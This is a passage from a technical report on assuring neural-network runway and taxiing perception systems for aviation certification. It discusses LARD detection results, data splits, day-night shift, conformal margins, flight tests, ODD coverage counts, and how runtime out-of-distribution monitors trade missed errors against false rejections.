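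*LARD* reports no detection scores, but later researchers have published some. *YOLO-RWY* (2024) presents a detector for fixed-wing drones, trained only on LARD's synthetic images. The table gives its AP on images shrunk to 640 pixels, as in training, and on 1,280-pixel images, without retraining.

| Test images | AP at 640 pixels | AP at 1,280 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, new runways | 0.760 | 0.785 |
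| Real, nominal | 0.611 | 0.744 |
| Real, edge cases | 0.413 | 0.517 |

At 640 pixels the detector scores 0.15 lower on ordinary real frames than on synthetic images. At 1,280 pixels this gap shrinks to 0.04, so most of it came from image size. Many of the real frames are 3,840 pixels wide, and a distant runway almost disappears when the frame shrinks to a sixth of that width. A company that tested only at 640 pixels might blame its synthetic training data for a loss caused by shrinking the images. For edge cases the gap is still 0.27 at 1,280 pixels, which suggests that the difficult conditions cause much of that loss.

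*YOLO-RWY* also reports accuracy by distance, which drops rapidly as the runway gets further away. On nominal real frames taken 80 to 160 seconds before landing, the new design's AP was 683% higher than the standard detector's, which must have been below 0.13 because AP cannot exceed 1. The training images cover the same range of distances, so these results show how difficulty varies within the ODD more than the effect of a shift. The difference between synthetic, nominal and edge images is a real shift, but its severity is not graded.

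These scores are also weaker as evidence for certification because the developers used results on the real test frames to choose how often to distort their training images. Those frames are therefore no longer an independent test set. The real frames are few, although they evidently help with training. Fine-tuning the detector on additional data, including the nominal real frames, raised its score on the edge cases from 0.413 to 0.579.

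### Why the split changes the answer

Suppose a company films approaches at six images a second and puts a random 85% of the images in its training set. For about 98% of the test images, the training set then contains an image taken a sixth of a second earlier or later, so the test measures how well the network handles more images from the same flights. If the company instead keeps all images of some runways out of training, the test measures how well the network handles a new runway, which is harder.

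Balduzzi and colleagues measured both on the same network, at one stage of its training. The network estimates several quantities that describe the runway's position in the image. The table covers one of them, the distance in pixels from the runway's vanishing point to its near end. The last column gives the share of errors that fall within the network's predicted uncertainty, which should be about 68%.

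| Validation images | Median error | 95th percentile | Within predicted uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches, Florida runway | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno runway | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error on new runways is about eleven times that on the random images. The network's predicted uncertainty also became far too small, so a system relying on it would accept bad estimates. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways and needed more varied data or a simpler design. Each set had about 2,000 images, so reporting only the first row would have been misleading despite the respectable sample size.

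Results on LARD follow a similar pattern. Zouzou and colleagues trained two detectors on 11,546 LARD images and validated them on 2,886 others, all synthetic. The two sets together contain one image fewer than LARD's whole training set, so the validation images almost certainly show the same 32 runways as the training images. The detectors' APs on the validation images were 0.97 and 0.94. The standard detector in *YOLO-RWY*, from the same family and with the same image size, had an AP of 0.754 on synthetic images of new runways. The detectors and their training differ, so the new runways may not account for the whole drop.

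The company should therefore hold out the same unit that it counts as an independent test, which is a whole approach for claims about known runways and a whole airport for claims about new ones. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports average corner errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels for its best output layer on 1,261 LARD validation images. These errors are well below the two pixels above which Valentin and colleagues expect large position errors. The result would support a claim about new airports only if the images came from airports absent from the network's training data.

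### One approach from five image sources

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) covers 260 of the world's busiest airports, half in the training set and half in the test set. Its images, about 110,000 in total, come from three satellite map services (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Each source renders the same aircraft positions, so differences in score between sources come mainly from how the images look.

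Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector on each of five image sources, one on each combination of four, and one on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the rest. Those trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps, which lay flat satellite photographs over the terrain, did reasonably well on each other's images but worse on the simulators'. Google Earth was the best single source, and the detector trained on all five had the best average. A developer could use this result to justify mixing image sources. It doesn't show how performance falls as test images differ more from the training images, because the study compares named sources without measuring how different they are. The test set also contains no real photographs.

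On the new airports, a detector from the same study scored 0.967 when a box needed only half overlap to count as correct, but 0.697 averaged over the ten overlap thresholds. It evidently located most new runways and lost points for imprecise boxes. An imprecise box can cut off part of the runway in a landing system that crops the image around the box before finding the corners.

Bougacha and colleagues also tested runway detection with the aircraft's position and angle outside the ODD, up to twice its limits. A detector trained only on runways within the ODD correctly detected 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in this outer band, and one trained on both the ODD and the outer band detected 7,808. This test could support an EASA robustness objective for small departures from the ODD's geometry, but it covers only clear weather, like the original LARD training set.

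### Day and night

The clearest figures for a change in lighting come from *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), which used real photographs that an Airbus research project had collected from an aircraft at 27 airports in the United States. The researchers trained a detector on 1,000 daytime photographs from 19 airports and tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night photographs from the other eight. They then added synthetic images from X-Plane to the training data, half of them night scenes. They did not train any detector on real night photographs.

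| Training images | AP by day | AP at night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real, daytime | 0.586 | 0.152 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 0.576 | 0.432 |
| Real and synthetic | 0.668 | 0.434 |
| Real and synthetic, with a method that aligns their features | 0.675 | 0.438 |

The detector trained on real daytime images lost about three quarters of its score at night. Training with synthetic images recovered much of the loss, but the best detector still scored about a third lower at night than by day. The study does not include a night score for a detector trained on synthetic daytime images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the night scenes and how much from the extra airports in the synthetic images, which cover 199 airports.

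These results also complicate those of *LARD 2.0*, in which X-Plane was the training source that transferred worst to other generated images. In a daytime-only experiment, Chigot and colleagues' detector trained on X-Plane alone scored 0.590 on real photographs, slightly more than the one trained on real images. They suggest that their detector had already learned useful features from everyday photographs before this training. A poor score on another renderer's images may therefore be weak evidence about performance on real photographs.

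The test covers only day and night, with no degrees of shift in between. It would give an applicant good grounds to exclude night from the ODD of a detector trained on daytime images. It gives weaker grounds for including night after adding synthetic images, because the test photographs come from only eight airports. Even if a detector worked perfectly at all eight, the 95% upper bound on the share of airports where it fails would be 31%.

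### The conformal prediction study

Zouzou and colleagues used conformal prediction to enlarge the detectors' boxes so that at least 70% would contain the whole runway. They divided the 30% miss rate equally among the four sides of the box and calculated a separate margin for each. They tried fixed margins in pixels and margins proportional to the size of the box.

The boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and the kind of margin. The excess over 70% probably comes from splitting the miss rate between the sides, which is cautious. Margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels made a large difference because the original boxes overlapped the runways well but usually cut off an edge. On a version of AP that also requires the box to contain the whole runway, the two detectors scored about 0.01 without margins and 0.53 to 0.57 with them.

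Zouzou and colleagues used a fifth of LARD's test set, in which about 4% of the images are real and the rest are synthetic. They report one coverage figure for both kinds together. If the method had failed on every real image, overall coverage would have dropped by only about 4 points, so the result is almost no evidence about real landings.

Both detectors were trained on synthetic images of other runways, so the test data differed from their training data. The calibration and test data probably matched, however, because the calibration images apparently came from the rest of the same test set. The conformal margins could therefore compensate for any accuracy the detectors lost on new runways. The study did not test what happens when the mix of images changes after calibration, and Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the test conditions.

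Of the landing studies, this one comes closest to the form EASA asks for in LM-04, since it states a rate in advance and checks it on data. But a 30% miss rate is far from any safety requirement. Coverage is also calculated only over the boxes the detector drew, so a runway it missed completely would not lower the figure.

### Flight tests in Florida

Balduzzi and colleagues flew Daedalean's landing system in March 2021, with FAA staff on board. The system used images from a camera under the wing of a Cessna 182 and gave guidance from about 2 to 0.3 nautical miles from the runway. The tests consisted of eighteen approaches at two airports and a landing at Melbourne, the team's base, after each flight.

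| Runway | Approaches in training data | Conditions | Test approaches | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | Early afternoon, scattered clouds | 4 | Guidance on all; brief losses in sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | Early afternoon, scattered clouds | 4 | Guidance on two, none on two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | Low sun and glare | 3 | Guidance on all |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | Around and after sunset | 7 | Guidance, starting closer to the runway as the light faded |
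| Melbourne 9L | 4 | Afternoon, then near darkness | 2 | Guidance in the afternoon, none in near darkness |

The two failures at Vero Beach happened because a parallel runway came into view first and the system could not settle on the intended one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The losses in sharp turns happened because the slow onboard computer could search for runways only every 1.4 seconds.

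The evening flight comes closest to a test under gradually worsening conditions. On the first approach to Sebastian 23, the system started giving guidance about 1.4 nautical miles out. This distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile until the final landing, when the light was well below the system's intended limits and the system never detected the runway. In the report, the FAA pilots also state that the system failed to detect the runway in the evening although they could see it. They may have meant the last landing, but the report does not reconcile their statement with its description of useful guidance in low light.

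These flights are now mainly of historical interest. The software was still in development, its check for out-of-distribution inputs was switched off, and the only reference was GPS, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres. The system gave no guidance on two of the seven approaches to runways absent from training. If the seven were independent, the exact binomial bound would put the failure rate below about 66% with 95% confidence. Both runways belong to the same airport, so even this loose bound does not apply to other new airports. The flights were still useful because they exposed specific causes of failure that a hazard analysis should include, such as parallel runways and a wrong runway width in a database.

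### TaxiNet by time of day and cloud cover

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, uses a neural network to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from images taken by a wing-mounted camera. A conventional controller steers from these estimates. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it on more than 4,000 runs in the X-Plane simulator. They drew the time of day at random between 6 am and 6 pm, and also varied the rain, the cloud type (six kinds) and the starting position, which was up to 8 metres off the centreline. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

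The system passed on only 55.2% of runs and left the runway on 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs and gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, the system always passed, so every failure came from the network.

TaxiNet's performance depended strongly on the time of day. It did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the image after noon when the sun is out. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. TaxiNet also veered off the runway where another runway crosses it and hides the markings.

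The researchers plotted the results by hour, which makes this a graded test of sorts. But the hour does not measure severity as fog density does, because performance rises in the morning and then fluctuates. A company could not turn these curves into a simple limit such as "clear skies only", because that limit would improve performance in the early morning and reduce it in the afternoon.

Retraining on images from the whole range of simulated conditions improved the results without increasing the size of the training set.

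| Network | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

The retrained networks performed consistently across times of day. Their training data covered the same range of simulated conditions as the tests, so their scores no longer measure performance under shift. The scores do show how much an applicant can gain by covering the ODD in training instead of relying on the network to extrapolate.

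Each sample is a whole run and the runs were random, so we can say with 95% confidence that the original network leaves the runway in fewer than about 10% of runs. This bound applies to one runway in one simulator, and to a mix of conditions that the researchers chose for variety. An applicant would have to replace that mix with the one expected in operation, or test each condition separately.

The choice of hours also affects the results of other simulator studies. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) ran a taxiing network 100 times in each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline and never much more than 1 metre away. That is a good result, but the tests left out the early morning, when Fremont and colleagues' network failed. The paper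 warns that success in normal conditions does not establish that the controller will always work, and mentions skid marks and reflective puddles as possible problems.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) calculated the starting positions from which a network would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway, both in the morning and at 9 pm. Some positions that were safe in the morning were unsafe at night. In one case the network confused a runway marking with the centreline. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) simulated a camera knocked out of alignment, and TaxiNet consistently failed. Each study compared only two conditions, so the results can reveal a hazard but not how much change the network can safely tolerate.

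*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) measures the probability that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline, in simulations with clear and overcast skies. A safety analyst can use this probability more directly than an average error, because it describes the aircraft's behaviour rather than a single image.

### Detecting other aircraft

None of these studies measured how well an airborne network detects other aircraft when flight data differ from training data. Balduzzi and colleagues describe their runway detector as essentially the same kind of system as the traffic detector in EASA's second project with Daedalean, since both combine a detection network with conventional tracking software. The runway results may therefore suggest what kinds of failure to expect, such as locking on to the wrong object, but their error rates do not apply to traffic detection.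 A runway has a standard shape and a known position, while another aircraft can appear anywhere in the image, at any angle, and may be only a few pixels wide.

The closest graded result comes from a study of drones in artificial fog by Levy Birkental and colleagues. Its cameras were on the ground, so the targets' sizes, backgrounds and movement differ from those seen in flight. For a traffic detector, an applicant would need independent encounters with other aircraft, graded by distance, background and visibility.

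### Conditions without a published measurement

The table lists conditions for which none of these studies gives a usable error rate, with the closest result available.

| Condition | Closest result |
| --- | --- |
| Real fog, rain or snow during an approach, graded by visibility | LARD's edge cases, which pool different difficulties |
| The change from daylight to darkness, in steps | Seven evening approaches at Sebastian |
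| Two changes at once in real images, such as haze at dusk | Time of day combined with clouds, in simulated taxiing |
| A dirty, ageing or replaced camera | A misaligned camera, in simulation |
| Loss of guidance per approach at many new airports | Seven approaches at Vero Beach |
| Other aircraft seen from the air | Drones seen from the ground in artificial fog |

Flight simulators can fill some of these gaps. Bougacha and colleagues plan to use them to vary clouds, other weather, lighting and season systematically, which could produce the first public falloff curves for runway detection. These curves would come from generated images, and artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog in the street-scene tests by Agnihotri and colleagues. An applicant would therefore also need real flights in bad weather.

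## Keeping operation within the conditions the data cover

A bound from test flights holds only in conditions like those of the tests. To use it in service, the company first writes down the conditions in which its detector may operate and shows that its data cover them. In flight, a *runtime monitor* then rejects inputs that look unfamiliar, and the pilots or another system take over. Both steps reduce the harm from η, the share of service approaches that resemble nothing in the tests and the dominant term in the earlier bound for shifted data.

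### Listing the conditions

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a short operational design domain (ODD) for a runway detector. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path that descends at 2.2° to 3.8°, and within 4° of the runway's line on either side. It may roll or turn by up to 10° and pitch down by up to 8°. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible in clear daylight, without fog or rain.

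Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images from LARD, the public set of runway images, were within the six numerical ranges of the operational design domain (ODD), about 64%, and the detector was trained on those alone. The check is easy, but it only removes images from outside the ODD and doesn't show that the remaining images cover all of it.

To show that, engineers cut each range into intervals, or *bins*, and count the combinations of bins that contain data. Ten bins for each of the six ranges give a million combinations. If the ODD also allows four levels each of visibility, cloud, sun height, season and runway surface, the count rises to about a billion. A camera taking ten images a second would need about 28,000 hours to collect one image of each combination, even if none repeated. EASA's check of all pairs of parameters needs far fewer images, because these eleven parameters have 2,860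 pairs of bins, and a few hundred well-chosen images could cover them all.

### Shrinking the count

Full coverage is easier to achieve for a smaller system. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of VerticalCAS, a research system that tells a pilot when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. VerticalCAS has only five inputs, and the paper reduces the number of input combinations in steps.

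| Step | Combinations |
| --- | --- |
| All bins of height difference (100), own vertical speed (32), the other aircraft's vertical speed (32), seconds to closest approach (60) and previous advice (9) | 55,296,000 |
| One value each for the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed | 192,000 |
| Without encounters judged unable to become dangerous | 76,416 |
| Covered by 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data | 2,001 |

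The existing data therefore covered 2.6% of the reduced space. That is poor coverage for almost two million rows, but the simulations were run for another purpose, and many rows fell into the same few bins. The method also lists every empty combination, so engineers can run the missing simulations.

The usefulness of the smaller count depends on whether the removed combinations matter. Some exclusions follow from physics. Stefani and colleagues limit the aircraft's vertical speed to 3,200 feet per minute and treat a height difference under 100 feet as a near collision. With ten seconds left, an aircraft can change its height by at most 533 feet, so a difference above 633 feet cannot become a near collision in time.

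Other exclusions are harder to defend. The reduction from 55 million to 192,000 holds the other aircraft's vertical speed at a single value, so the result does not cover encounters in which that aircraft climbs or descends. Stefani and colleagues also drop encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. A faulty network could make such an encounter dangerous by advising the pilot to reverse vertical direction, so an authority might want these combinations included.

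One data point is enough to count a combination as covered, so coverage shows that a test took place there, not that the network gave the right answer. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient. To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 in every combination, engineers would need 30,000 failure-free tests in each, or about 2.3 billion simulated encounters in total. A computer running a thousand a second would finish in four weeks, but a company that has to photograph runways cannot generate its tests this way.

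### Filled ranges in the wrong proportions

Data can fill a range and still follow the wrong distribution. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a companion paper from the same research group, examines this problem in a vertical and a horizontal collision-avoidance system. It sets a target distribution for each input and measures how far the simulation data depart from it, using relative entropy and Cramér's V, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The verdicts in the table come from that paper.

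| Input | Bins with data | Relative entropy | Cramér's V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.001, excellent |
| Height difference | 90% | 1.04, fail | 0.17, good |
| Own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55, fail | 0.24, moderate |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99% | 1.12, fail | 0.28, moderate |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16, fail | 0.56, fail |

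The height differences fill 90% of their bins, but most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads across 2,800 feet on each side. The two measures give different results for how bad this is. Relative entropy rises sharply with empty bins, which the calculation treats as holding one millionth of the data. An empty bin that should hold 1% adds about 0.09, and seven of them are enough for a "fail". With one thousandth instead, each such bin would add only 0.02.

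They had first tried the chi-squared test, which EASA names as a suitable method. It rejected every input, including the time to closest approach, which matches its target almost perfectly. With more data, the test rejects smaller deviations. If 50.2% of the points fall in one half of a range that should divide evenly, the data pass with 10,000 points and fail with 1.97 million. The test also assumes that the rows are independent, but they come from successive moments of the same simulated encounters.

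The verdicts also depend on the target, which Stefani and colleagues chose by expert judgement because they had no records of real encounters. They acknowledge that some failures partly reflect a target that was too broad, since real encounters cluster at small height differences. A narrower target could turn a fail into a pass with no change to the data or the network. An applicant would therefore have to agree targets with the authority, preferably based on surveillance records, before collecting data.

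This method also checks inputs one at a time, so it would not detect that a runway data set had no images of haze at dusk.

### Why a list of ranges doesn't fix the images

For a camera system, there is a further gap because images can differ in ways the parameters do not record. Cima and colleagues explain this as a projection, in which listing an image's distance, visibility and sun height reduces hundreds of thousands of pixel values to three numbers. If a set of images follows the right distribution, the three numbers do too, but the numbers can follow the right distribution when the images do not. For example, the company's images and the airline's could match exactly on all three numbers even if the company filmed only airports among green fields and the airline flies to deserts.

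In one of their examples, a network trained to detect aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part, a feature that an engineer listing operating conditions would probably not think to include.

Engineers can narrow the gap by adding properties of the image itself, such as its average brightness, contrast and *entropy*, a measure of how much texture it contains. Cima and colleagues suggest computing these for parts of an image as well as the whole, because a distant aircraft occupies only a small part. They also warn that automatic correction may not solve the problem, because a dark picture that software has brightened to the usual level may contain less information than one taken in good light.

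In their first joint project, EASA and Daedalean proposed a more powerful tool, the *distribution discriminator*. This statistical model assesses whether an image fits the required distribution without using a list of named parameters. One way to build it is with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The network rebuilds images similar to its training images well, so a large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar image. The discriminator avoids some of the human bias in choosing parameters, but engineers can't easily explain its results, which are statistical evidence rather than a definite yes or no. Before approval, it is also limited to the images engineers give it, so a discriminator trained on the company's images can flag a desert runway only if someone shows it one.

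The MLEAP Consortium looked for a method that would directly assess whether data are complete and representative. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties, reviewed over 80 publications and tools, and tested the most promising on small practice data sets, then larger ones, and finally aviation data. None of the methods isolated even a few of the factors. The tests gave useful information for tables of numbers and images, but not for speech. The consortium sensibly recommends starting from the ODD, which sets out what data to collect, and then using the trained network's errors to find what is still missing. Experts must still judge whether the data are complete and representative.

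### What a monitor can look at

Since the data will have gaps, the company needs a way to detect them in flight. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three kinds of input that a network may misread, using the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but hardly appears in the training data. A common sign may be well represented and still confuse the network because training failed to capture it. These three cases suit different monitors.

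| What the monitor checks | Example for a landing system | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODD parameters | GPS and motion sensors show whether the aircraft is on a permitted path | Unfamiliar scenes on a permitted path |
| The input image | Brightness and texture lie within the range of the training images | Unfamiliar objects in ordinary light |
| The network's internal signals | The signals resemble those from correct detections | Errors that produce ordinary signals |
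| The output | The four runway corners fit the runway's known shape | Errors that keep the shape intact |

Dario and colleagues tested the monitors for ODD parameters, images and internal signals together. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the six ranges. The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejected any image with a value that was extreme compared with the training set. The internal monitor recorded the signals in the network's last layer for correct detections in training, drew boxes around groups of these signals, and rejected detections whose signals fell outside every box.

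A small detector missed the runway, drew a false box or placed the box too loosely in 20.2% of 2,212 generated images of 79 new runways.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Rejected although the detector was right | Wrong and accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| ODD parameters | 20.5% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Image | 19.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
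| Internal signals | 10.6% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together cut the share of images that are wrong and accepted from 20.2% to 10.5%. Most of that gain comes from rejecting so many images, since the monitors reject 40.8% of them and rejecting that many at random would have lowered the share to 12.0%. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows that an image that passes all three monitors is only slightly more likely to be right than an unchecked one. Only the internal monitor did clearly better than chance, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection at the same rate.

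The researchers conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, but that they reject too many good images for safety-critical use. The test is also simple. All the images are computer-generated, the ODD monitor ignores weather because LARD does not record it, and the image monitor uses four simple measurements although stronger methods exist.

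### Monitors on internal signals and outputs

Valentin and colleagues examine the patterns inside their network, which divides an image into 256 patches and describes each by 384 numbers. They find 512 patterns that recur in these numbers. Some respond to runway edges, threshold markings or the horizon, and others to the textures or colours of one image source. They automatically classify a pattern as "content" if it is about equally active in images from all four of their sources. About 82% of the weight in the network's final step falls on content patterns.

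Their monitor then checks which patterns are active. It rejects by default, and active patterns can only count towards acceptance. It needs 34 of the 512 patterns to tell usable images from unusable ones with an *AUROC* of 0.96. This is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen usable image as more acceptable than a randomly chosen unusable one.

The score is impressive, but it makes the monitor seem closer to meeting aviation needs than it is. If the monitor's ratings of usable and unusable images followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC that missed 5% of unusable images would also reject about 20% of usable ones. The unusable images were also an easy case, because they were crops from the same pictures with all four runway corners out of the frame. The test therefore shows that the monitor detects a missing runway, but not that it would flag a hazy image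 in which the network is about to misplace the runway. Valentin and colleagues add that if all four sources share a feature such as clear skies, their method would wrongly count patterns that respond to it as content.

A monitor can check the network's output instead of judging whether the input resembles the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* adapts a technique that GPS receivers use to find a faulty satellite. The network gives a position and a margin of error for each runway corner. A computer finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit all four corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares these points with the network's. The four corners give eight coordinates, and the check is possible because only six are needed to determine position and attitude. If the mismatch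 is too large for the stated margins, the monitor rejects the result.

In the paper's test, the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's output. The mismatches for these cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. No aircraft position could explain the shifted corners, so the method is well suited to detecting this kind of error.

The check has two weak points. It relies on the network's margins, which were about 20% too narrow even on familiar images, so a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 1,000 would give about eight. It is also weaker when the errors in the four corners are correlated, and according to the paper, perfectly matched errors would be undetectable. A network that locks on to a parallel runway of the same size makes this kind of mistake, because all four corners fit a real runway. Parallel runways had already confused Daedalean's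 system in the Florida flights.

### Watching for gradual change

A different kind of monitor looks for change across many flights. In 2022, *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* tested this approach on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi along a runway's centreline. After each taxi run, the method pairs a new image with an old one, and a small network predicts which is newer. If conditions have not changed, its predictions are no better than chance. A running score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after each correct prediction and by 0.54 after each wrong one. The method raises an alert when the score reaches 100.

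Without a shift, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, and the method gave two false alerts in 300 trials. When the light faded gradually from afternoon to night, it raised an alert in all 100 trials, after 14 runs on average. An earlier method took 161 runs and missed the shift in a third of the trials. The score can reach 100 in 13 runs at the fastest, if every guess is correct, so 14 runs is close to the best possible with this score.

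The guarantee covers only false alerts. Nobody can guarantee how soon the method detects a shift, because a very small shift is hard to distinguish from none. The method also cannot reject a single strange image, because one image cannot show a trend. It would suit detecting an ageing camera or a change of season across a fleet, which EASA expects operators to watch for. A separate monitor would have to protect each landing.

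### Adding the monitor to the failure rate

With a monitor, three numbers determine how much unfamiliar conditions add to the failure rate:

added failure rate = u × m × f.

Here u is the share of approaches outside the conditions the data cover, m is the share of these that the monitor misses, and f is the detector's failure rate on the missed ones. Suppose 1% of the airline's approaches lie outside the ODD, the monitor misses 5% of them, and the network fails on 20% of those it misses. Then

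0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Without the monitor, the same approaches would add 20 in 10,000. If the detector's bound for familiar conditions is also 1 in 10,000, the total is 2 in 10,000.

The least certain number is f, since it describes the detector where the company has no data. A cautious analyst would set it to 1, as the earlier formula with η did, which makes the added rate 5 in 10,000. The company could instead test m and f together. If it flew 300 independent unfamiliar approaches without an undetected failure, it could claim with 95% confidence that m × f is at most 1%, the value in the example. If it flew another 300 trial flights on the airline's routes and none were unfamiliar, they would support the figure of 1% for u. For 95% confidence in all three claims together, the company would need about 410 flights for each of these two tests and about 41,000 instead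 of 30,000 for the detector's own bound.

The monitor's false rejections cost something too. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of familiar approaches, and the airline group flies 5,000 approaches a day.

| Per day | Unfamiliar approaches (50) | Familiar approaches (4,950) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor rejects | 47.5 | 247.5 |
| Monitor accepts | 2.5 | 4,702.5 |

About five of every six rejections are false, because familiar approaches are much more common than unfamiliar ones. Pilots who see mostly false alarms may stop taking the alarms seriously. The false rejections are also failures themselves, since the system loses its guidance on 5% of familiar approaches, about 500 times the rate that Durand and colleagues allow for a missed runway.

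At 1,200 images per approach, a monitor that reacted to any single rejected image would interrupt almost every landing, even with a false rejection rate of 1% per image. A company can make the monitor more tolerant, but then m rises. It can also have the monitor act only when unfamiliar images persist for several seconds. A monitor is therefore most useful where a wrong output is much more dangerous than none, as in an automatic landing.

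### Novelty is not error

The most common objection to monitors is that they detect unfamiliar inputs, while the danger comes from wrong outputs. A network may handle a new scene well and fail on an ordinary one. The figures from Dario and colleagues support this. Their detector was right on 78% of the images that the ODD monitor rejected, only slightly less often than on those the monitor accepted.

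This objection matters less for the sum above because the bound from the test flights already counts errors on familiar inputs. A novelty monitor only has to remove inputs that the bound does not cover, and rejecting a few familiar ones does not harm the bound. However, the monitor will not make up for a weak detector. If a detector is wrong on a fifth of familiar images, it will still be wrong on roughly a fifth of the images that remain after the monitor has removed the unfamiliar ones.

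### The miss rate depends on the test

A harder problem is that engineers measure the miss rate on unfamiliar inputs they choose themselves. Dario and colleagues altered their test images in five ways at three strengths. The image monitor accepted 81% of the unaltered images, and the table gives the share of altered images it accepted.

| Alteration | Slight | Medium | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
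| Random noise | Under 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Brightness | 19% | 2% | 0% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Fog | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 80% | 81% | 28% |

A company that tested with strong fog would report a miss rate of 5%. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor accepts as many images as it does when they are unaltered, but the detector is wrong on 41% of the accepted images. If those shares held for whole approaches, and 1% of approaches had this blur, the added failure rate would be 33 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

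The image monitor presumably misses this blur because the blur leaves the four measured properties almost unchanged. Adding the internal monitor helped a little, cutting the accepted share from 81% to 67%. In strong fog, however, the image monitor rejects 95% of the images, although the detector would have been right on most of them.

Engineers can reduce this problem by treating each kind of unfamiliar condition as one observation, as they do with airports. They would build the monitor without data from some kinds, then test it on those. If it catches all of 20 kinds chosen at random from a long list, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 14% of the kinds on the list. This bound is much weaker than a 5% miss rate measured on thousands of foggy images, but it is closer to what the company needs to know. It doesn't cover conditions that nobody put on the list. After approval,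 the airline could examine a random sample of accepted approaches and correct the estimate.

### Something has to take over

ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes an arrangement in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function and switches to a simple, trusted one when the aircraft approaches an unsafe state. Some engineers hope that such a monitor will let them install a network with little assurance of its own. EASA has not recognised the standard as a means of compliance, and Cima and colleagues object to relying on it for complex tasks. They argue that a monitor that has to recognise an obstructed runway is about as hard to build as the detector it monitors, and that the effort would probably be better spent on the detector. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal failures, so a system that failed often would still not do its job.

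The argument applies most strongly to monitors that repeat the network's task, and less to a check of GPS position or the runway's shape, which uses different information and far simpler software. Cima and colleagues themselves treat OOD detection as an essential component. They want the network, the tracking software and the OOD monitor to be assured together at a high level, and they do not accept adding a safety switch as a reason to lower that level.

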